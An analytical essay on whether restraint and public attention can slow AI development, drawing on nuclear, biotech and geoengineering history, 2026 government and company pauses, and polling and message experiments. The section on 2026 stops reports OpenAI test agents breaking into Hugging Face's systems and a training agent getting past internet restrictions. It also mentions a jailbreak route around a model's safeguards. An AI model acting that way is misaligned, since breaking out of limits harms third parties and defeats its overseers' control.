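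An experiment at the Livermore laboratory in California supports the same conclusion. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design but didn't have to build the bomb, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble at that stage.

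The end of nuclear testing is the closest thing to a real experiment in forgetting a technology. The United States voluntarily paused testing for three years from 1958. Some senior staff left, and the younger designers came to trust their computer programs more. When testing resumed, they learned from one explosion that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their warheads. The United States stopped testing again in 1992. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) found the remaining designers trying to train successors who would have to look after weapons they could never test. A change as small as a new glue in an old warhead could frighten a design team.

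But the country still has its arsenal because it kept the laboratories open and paid for simulations. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that disarmament becomes hard to reverse only when a country takes apart the whole system behind the weapons, including the materials, the institutions, the skills and what the weapons mean to people. The skills are lost as a side effect of stopping almost everything else.

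AI know-how would be harder to lose than warhead know-how. Training a leading model surely takes tacit skill, which is one reason companies compete so hard for experienced engineers. But a warhead needs experienced people even after it is built, because two warheads built to the same design at different times can differ, and someone has to judge whether a scratched part matters. Copies of an AI model are identical, and people who have never trained a model can run one, so existing models would keep working even if every AI researcher retired. Forgetting how to train models could prevent only new ones, and only after a halt far longer than any that governments are considering.

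### Technologies that people chose not to use

Two collections of cases challenge the idea that people always build whatever is useful. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has gathered about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, held back or abandoned a technology, though many still need proper study. The research group AI Impacts keeps a shorter list of technologies that people had a large incentive to pursue but didn't.

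AI Impacts has closely studied the case of geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. Nobody has done it on a large scale. Climate scientists and campaigners also prevented most research for decades, and opponents of experiments then argued that nobody had shown the method to be safe. But the taboo lasted only while scientists kept to it. The field had been nearly dormant for a generation when the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo, and it revived almost at once. The number of papers rose more than 20-fold in two years, although this multiple exaggerates the change because the starting number was tiny.

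Human germline editing changes an embryo's genes in ways that the child can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many countries forbid the practice, and since the end of 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for trials. By 2025 the only other publicly reported birth was of a third child from He's work. But the restraint has held only for births, while laboratories have kept editing embryos for research and the tools have become cheaper and more accurate. In 2025 American start-ups were raising money to work towards edited babies.

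Europe's restraint on genetically modified crops has lasted longer. The European Union approved no new ones between October 1998 and May 2004. Its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, and in 2015 more than half of the member states used a new right to ban its cultivation. The restraint is mostly limited to farming in Europe. Europe imports millions of tonnes of modified soya every year for animal feed, and farmers in the Americas grow modified crops widely. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, and know-how went with it. In December 2025 European negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for many gene-edited plants. Companies can supply these plants quickly because research never stopped elsewhere.

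The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a technology that seems to have been given up may still be in development. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty stopped the programmes of countries that meant to obey it, but one of the largest in the world continued for about 20 years. Violations were hard to detect because the convention had no inspectors and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

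The collections leave out cases like the Soviet programme, in which people went ahead anyway. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes a case only if somebody could have expected to gain from a technology and held back because of harms to others. The Soviet programme appears in the group's summary only in a footnote about what governments do in secret. Such a list can prove that restraint is possible, but it can't show how often restraint works. For example, 160 cases of restraint would be 80% of the total if people had been tempted by 200 technologies, but 1.6% if they had been tempted by 10,000.

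Some of the cases are also poor evidence of restraint. Electric cars had a good share of the American market around 1900 and then lost it to petrol cars, but weak batteries explain much of that. Counting such cases overstates restraint, while historians will have missed many abandoned projects because these leave few traces, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

### Use, the next step and knowledge

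In these cases, people often stopped others from using a technology and sometimes from developing it further, but they almost never erased existing knowledge. Premise 4 is therefore close to true of knowledge and false of use. The interesting cases are about development, because attention increases capability mostly by making later steps happen sooner.

Stopping the use of a technology can slow its development. AI Impacts found that until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost of nuclear plants by a similar fraction, which is the normal pattern. Regulation and public opposition then led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer designs, so they learned more slowly and nuclear power stayed expensive. A limit on selling AI models might work similarly, because sales pay for the next round of chips. But AI Impacts is very unsure how far this applies to AI, since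 a company might develop dangerous systems without selling much first.

AI Impacts gives several reasons why restraint may be harder with AI:

- Taboos work best in small fields, and AI already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it.
- Inspectors can recognise a half-built nuclear plant, but a data centre that is training a model looks much like one that is updating a search engine.
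- Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so a country that stops most plants removes most of the danger. A single powerful AI system might endanger everybody.
- Much of the value of geoengineering or faster vaccines would have gone to the public, whereas AI companies expect to keep a large part of what their models earn.

The last reason matters most for the ratchet argument. If nobody could have profited much from geoengineering, its absence is weak evidence of how people behave when profits are large. The germline and crop cases are better evidence because companies did stand to gain. In those cases, restraint stopped use in some places but let development continue.

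Some restraint lasts partly because officials get blamed for approving harmful products but rarely for blocking useful ones. This matters only where a product needs approval before release. AI models in the United States don't need it, so officials there mostly face pressure not to restrict them.

### What governments and companies stopped in 2026

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could withdraw a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more tightly restricted Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable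 way to check who was a foreigner, so it switched the models off for all customers.

The order's legal basis was export control, which normally determines who may receive sensitive goods and technology. An analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of these powers for such a purpose. The government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

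*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Mythos 5 returned in part on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added new safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) adds that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would now fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The order stopped use for 18 days. It didn't require Anthropic to stop training other models or to delete anything, although cutting off foreign staff may have slowed some of its research. Customers could still use Opus 4.8, a slightly older model, so they lost only the newer model's improvements over it. Even if the order had halted all progress at Anthropic, the delay would have been about a tenth of the six months by which the earlier calculation assumes attention brings progress forward. The order worked only because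 the weights were on Anthropic's own servers.

The block ended quickly partly because of who made the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as formally the Commerce Department's but in practice the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. The government's testing institute seems to have examined the model days before the order, but its results had little influence. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls what followed a fragile truce. The block relied on a power in existing law that remains available, so a president could use it again within a day or just as easily decline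 to.

The administration used a lighter measure to hold back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, asking the company to limit the release to approved partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government delayed the model and then approved it, according to Transformer.

Companies have gone further than the government and stopped some training. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). OpenAI said that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026).

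In September an agent in another training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported a much broader pause, which covered training, testing and running the most capable models with tools. The company set no date for resuming and wanted to be confident in additional safeguards first. Days later Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits set for it.

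| Stop | Who acted, and on what authority | How long | What stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, under export controls | 18 days | Use | The models, training, older Claude models |
| GPT-5.6 | The administration, by request | Until officials approved it | Wide release | The model, use by approved partners |
| Some reinforcement learning at OpenAI | OpenAI, by its own choice | Two weeks | Training | Released models |
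| Training, testing and tool use at OpenAI | OpenAI, by its own choice | From late September, no end date | Training and some use | Weights and methods |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, by its own choice | No new release date | Public release | The finished model |

None of these stops removed knowledge. If anything, the OpenAI incidents added to it, because the company learned how its agents behave when they find a way out. That may help it build safer and more capable models. OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the model is finished, and the company can release it whenever it decides the problem is solved, or train a successor with the same methods.

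The pauses in training are the better counterexample to premise 4, because they delayed the next step. But OpenAI chose them and can end them, just as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A pause at one company delays the world's progress only if that company is the leader and its rivals don't use the time to catch up. By the estimate Gan uses, catching up would take them about a year, so a two-week pause would do the leader little harm but would also barely slow progress. A longer pause would slow progress more, but it would also harm the company more, so it is less likely without a law that binds everyone.

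Texas has paused grid approvals for new data centres. Data centres outlast any one model, so a month of delay in building them could matter more than a month without Fable 5. The pause leaves existing data centres running and delays the electricity for future ones. Companies can weaken it by building in other states or generating their own power.

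## Polls and message experiments on how long attention to AI lasts

Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said in 2026 that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres, a year after he had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development". Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe him as one of several Republicans who changed position as public opposition grew. Politicians' willingness to follow the public matters for premise 3 of the ratchet argument because, if attention to AI lasts or keeps returning, campaigners can win back a repealed rule.

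### Concern since 2021

Each year from 2021 to 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Survey dates | Adults | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% |
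| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |

Concern jumped by 14 points in the eight months when ChatGPT spread and prominent researchers signed open letters about AI's dangers, and these figures can't separate their effects. Concern then barely moved for two years. Downs's issue-attention cycle suggests it would fall after such a jump, but Downs was writing about interest in a problem, which can drop while people remain worried.

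Polls from late 2026 used different questions from Pew's, so they don't extend its series, but they show no sign that concern has eased. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

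In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* adds that 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Half of respondents said AI was good for them personally. People can hold all of these views without ever writing to a politician about them.

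### AI's rank in the November 2026 election

Few voters chose AI when they had to name the one issue that mattered most. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults, taken in the last days before the vote. Among registered voters, 48% named the cost of living as the top issue, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which leaves at most 13% for all other issues, including AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy. The lowest figure for AI itself comes from Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that he said at a webinar that AI was the bottom option, at 1% of what drove people's votes.

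The answers were very different when pollsters asked about data centres directly. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called them "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters. American networks usually share their exit polling, so both findings probably come from the same poll.

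Both sets of numbers can be right, because a voter who considers data centres a major factor may still pick the economy if allowed only one answer. Data centres are also partly an economic issue, since people blame them for higher electricity bills. People also tend to call things important when a pollster brings them up. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% of registered voters said limiting data centres was very important or the most important issue, and 38% said the same about keeping transgender girls out of girls' sports. In late 2026, AI could therefore help decide votes once a candidate raised it, but few voters put it first on their own.

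WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters also decided 41 local contests on data centres. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. Places usually hold such votes because residents are already angry, so these results overstate national opposition, but polls also found large majorities against having a data centre nearby.

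These measures are unusual among governance gains because they act directly on sites and power connections, the longest-lasting part of a capability gain. If they last as long as most voter-approved state policies, they could outlive several generations of chips. But a few dozen local votes won't change the national total much.

### What the message experiments measured

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

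Messages about jobs scored best on average, followed by children. Existential risk scored worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Wording mattered less than theme. The exception was a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, which lowered the mental health average. Without that message, the theme scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

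The method can only rank messages against one another. Everyone in the survey saw at least one message, so the scores don't measure how many people any message would move, and even the top-ranked one might move very few. The focus groups gave a reason to suspect this of the jobs theme, because participants cared deeply about work but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, not a political matter. Several of the researchers also work in campaigning or public communication, and most of their paper is an argument for concrete messages that comes before the test.

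Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and published the results in March 2026. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated preference. Extinction motivated people least in both studies. The results on jobs differ, perhaps because the American test had no environmental theme. The later fights over data centres suggest that such a theme might have ranked first there too.

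Even if messages about extinction are weak, they may not undermine other messages about AI. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about AI's present harms.

An experiment can show how long such effects last only if researchers question the same people again weeks later. Trippenbach and colleagues finished their fieldwork in two days, and the British index measured how people felt soon after reading, so neither shows how long the effects lasted. Research on other subjects gives reason to doubt that they persist. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised when television advertisements for the governor of Texas ran, and found that the effect on voters was strong but mostly gone within about a week.

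Both message tests also left out the appeal to beat China, which is the race framing at the centre of premise 2. The nearest evidence is AP-NORC's list of priorities, in which slightly under half of adults rated competing with China as highly important, compared with about eight in ten for human control. Republicans cared more about competing with China than Democrats did. The ratings suggest that ordinary Americans don't instinctively see AI as a race, but they don't show what people would want after a month of hearing that it is one. Researchers could test this by giving the race argument to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone whether the government should help companies build faster.

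### The case for avoiding attention

Even if advocates can raise attention to AI, Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that they usually shouldn't. Once an aspect of AI becomes politically prominent, he thinks, policy on it depends less on AI than on the general mood. He expects voters to blame AI for unemployment whatever caused it, and politicians to attach AI to causes they already care about. An opponent of big corporations would treat it as a corporate problem, and a critic of social media would treat it as a child-safety problem. How far regulation goes would then depend on whether the link to the older grievance sticks and how bad people feel about that grievance, neither of which advocates control.

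Leicht also expects the public to misjudge both the benefits and the dangers of AI. The benefits will be spread thinly across the economy, while a factory or office that closes is easy to see. He worries most about misuse in cyberattacks and biology, and about models that act unpredictably, and these dangers may give little warning before something goes badly wrong.

The opposition to data centres fits his account fairly well. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 adults why they opposed a data centre in their community. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good also opposed data centres, so the two attitudes are connected, but people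 mostly talk about effects such as water use and noise.

Leicht makes two exceptions. Some policies, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses, can't pass without public pressure. Attention is also effective at blocking policies, as when a mixed coalition defeated the proposed bans on state AI laws without agreeing on anything else. He would keep frontier safety rules and treaties out of the spotlight, because he believes a clumsy version of either could do more harm than having none. He would also have advocates and companies spend money to persuade politicians to talk about something else for a while. One objection is that this keeps the public out of a decision that affects everyone. Leicht admits that this troubles him, but answers that elected representatives may reasonably have until the next presidential election to try, after which voters can judge the result.

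The earlier arithmetic can show what volatility costs. With a half-life of four years for standing rules, the chance that a rule is in force is:

| Assumption | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Repealed rules never return | 59% | 18% |
| Rules return half as fast as governments repeal them | 64% | 38% |
| The same, but repeal and return both happen twice as fast | 47% | 34% |
| Rules return as fast as governments repeal them | 68% | 52% |

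Attention that only makes politics more volatile, as in the third row, lowers the chance by 17 points after three years and by four points after ten. In the long run, the chance depends only on the ratio between the two speeds. Leicht's worry is therefore most serious if the critical period is close. The table assumes that a repealed rule comes back as good as it was, so it leaves out his other worry, imprecision. The voluntary testing scheme that replaced Biden's reporting duty is a reason to doubt that assumption.

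### The case for an organised public

Many campaigners reply that companies lobby all the time, so they will defeat a rule that nobody is watching. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared nearly 1,800 American policy questions over two decades and found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did, while organised interests and the wealthy had a substantial effect. Campaigners read this as a description of politics when the public isn't paying attention. On their reading, the lobbyists and access that money buys work best while a subject is technical, and money buys less influence once a politician could lose a seat over the subject.

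Britain's Online Safety Act is the main example. Companies and free-speech groups dislike it, and more than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it. But the government has extended it, adding duties on intimate images and chatbots, because protecting children is popular with supporters of every party.

The 2026 election partly supports them. Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by Silicon Valley investors, announced about $100 million when it launched in August 2025. Yet *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories. Voters also elected the legislators who wrote California's frontier AI law and Colorado's original AI law to the House. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, in a year of high fuel prices and a war with Iran, and they might have beaten the industry's candidates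 even if AI had not been an issue.

Leicht also answers the lobbying objection. He argues that supporters of regulation now have money, expertise and allies in Washington, and that the threat of a populist backlash should push companies to compromise before it arrives. He blames companies that refuse every rule for forcing their opponents to stir up the public. The threat works only if companies believe it, and the election has probably made it more believable. Both sides therefore partly depend on a public that could become angry, but they disagree about whether to make it angry now.

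The harder problem for the campaigners is that an organised public might not defend frontier safety rules. Hundreds of local groups have formed to fight data centres, while PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. A group that formed over water supplies has no obvious reason to object if a president cancels a duty to report safety tests. Parents whose children were covered by the Online Safety Act defended it, but frontier safety rules have no such group, and the message tests suggest that warnings about extinction won't create one.

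### What brings attention back

The evidence suggests that events renew public attention to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 pause letter, the statement on extinction risk and the first international AI summit. Searches rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Search indices usually show volume relative to the highest point, so "near zero" may hide some interest in 2023. Even so, reports of deaths that any parent could imagine raised searches more than three events planned by campaigners and governments.

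Something similar happened in Washington in 2026, when new cyber capabilities frightened an administration that had repealed its predecessor's rules. American gun laws followed the same pattern. The huge marches after the 2018 Parkland school shooting produced no major federal law, but Congress passed modest gun legislation in June 2022, a month after the Uvalde shooting. Campaigners had kept proposals ready in the meantime.

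But each event renews attention to its own subject. The public debate has moved from extinction in 2023 to children and chatbots in 2025 and data centres in 2026, and of these only extinction is close to what a frontier safety rule is for. A repealed chatbot rule could return after the next tragedy. A rule on testing for dangerous capabilities will probably return only after an incident involving them, and if the critical period has begun by then, that incident may be the catastrophe the rule was meant to prevent.

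These polls measure the public, while premise 2 depends mostly on a small number of investors and officials. Nobody polls that group regularly, but their behaviour suggests that they respond to different things than the public does. Pew's measure of concern fell by one point between 2024 and 2025, while the four largest buyers of AI equipment raised their spending by 65%. Days after voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they were on the ballot, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build them overseas. Public worry can last for years without making investors more cautious, and an official who sees AI as a race can respond to public opposition by looking for other ways to build.
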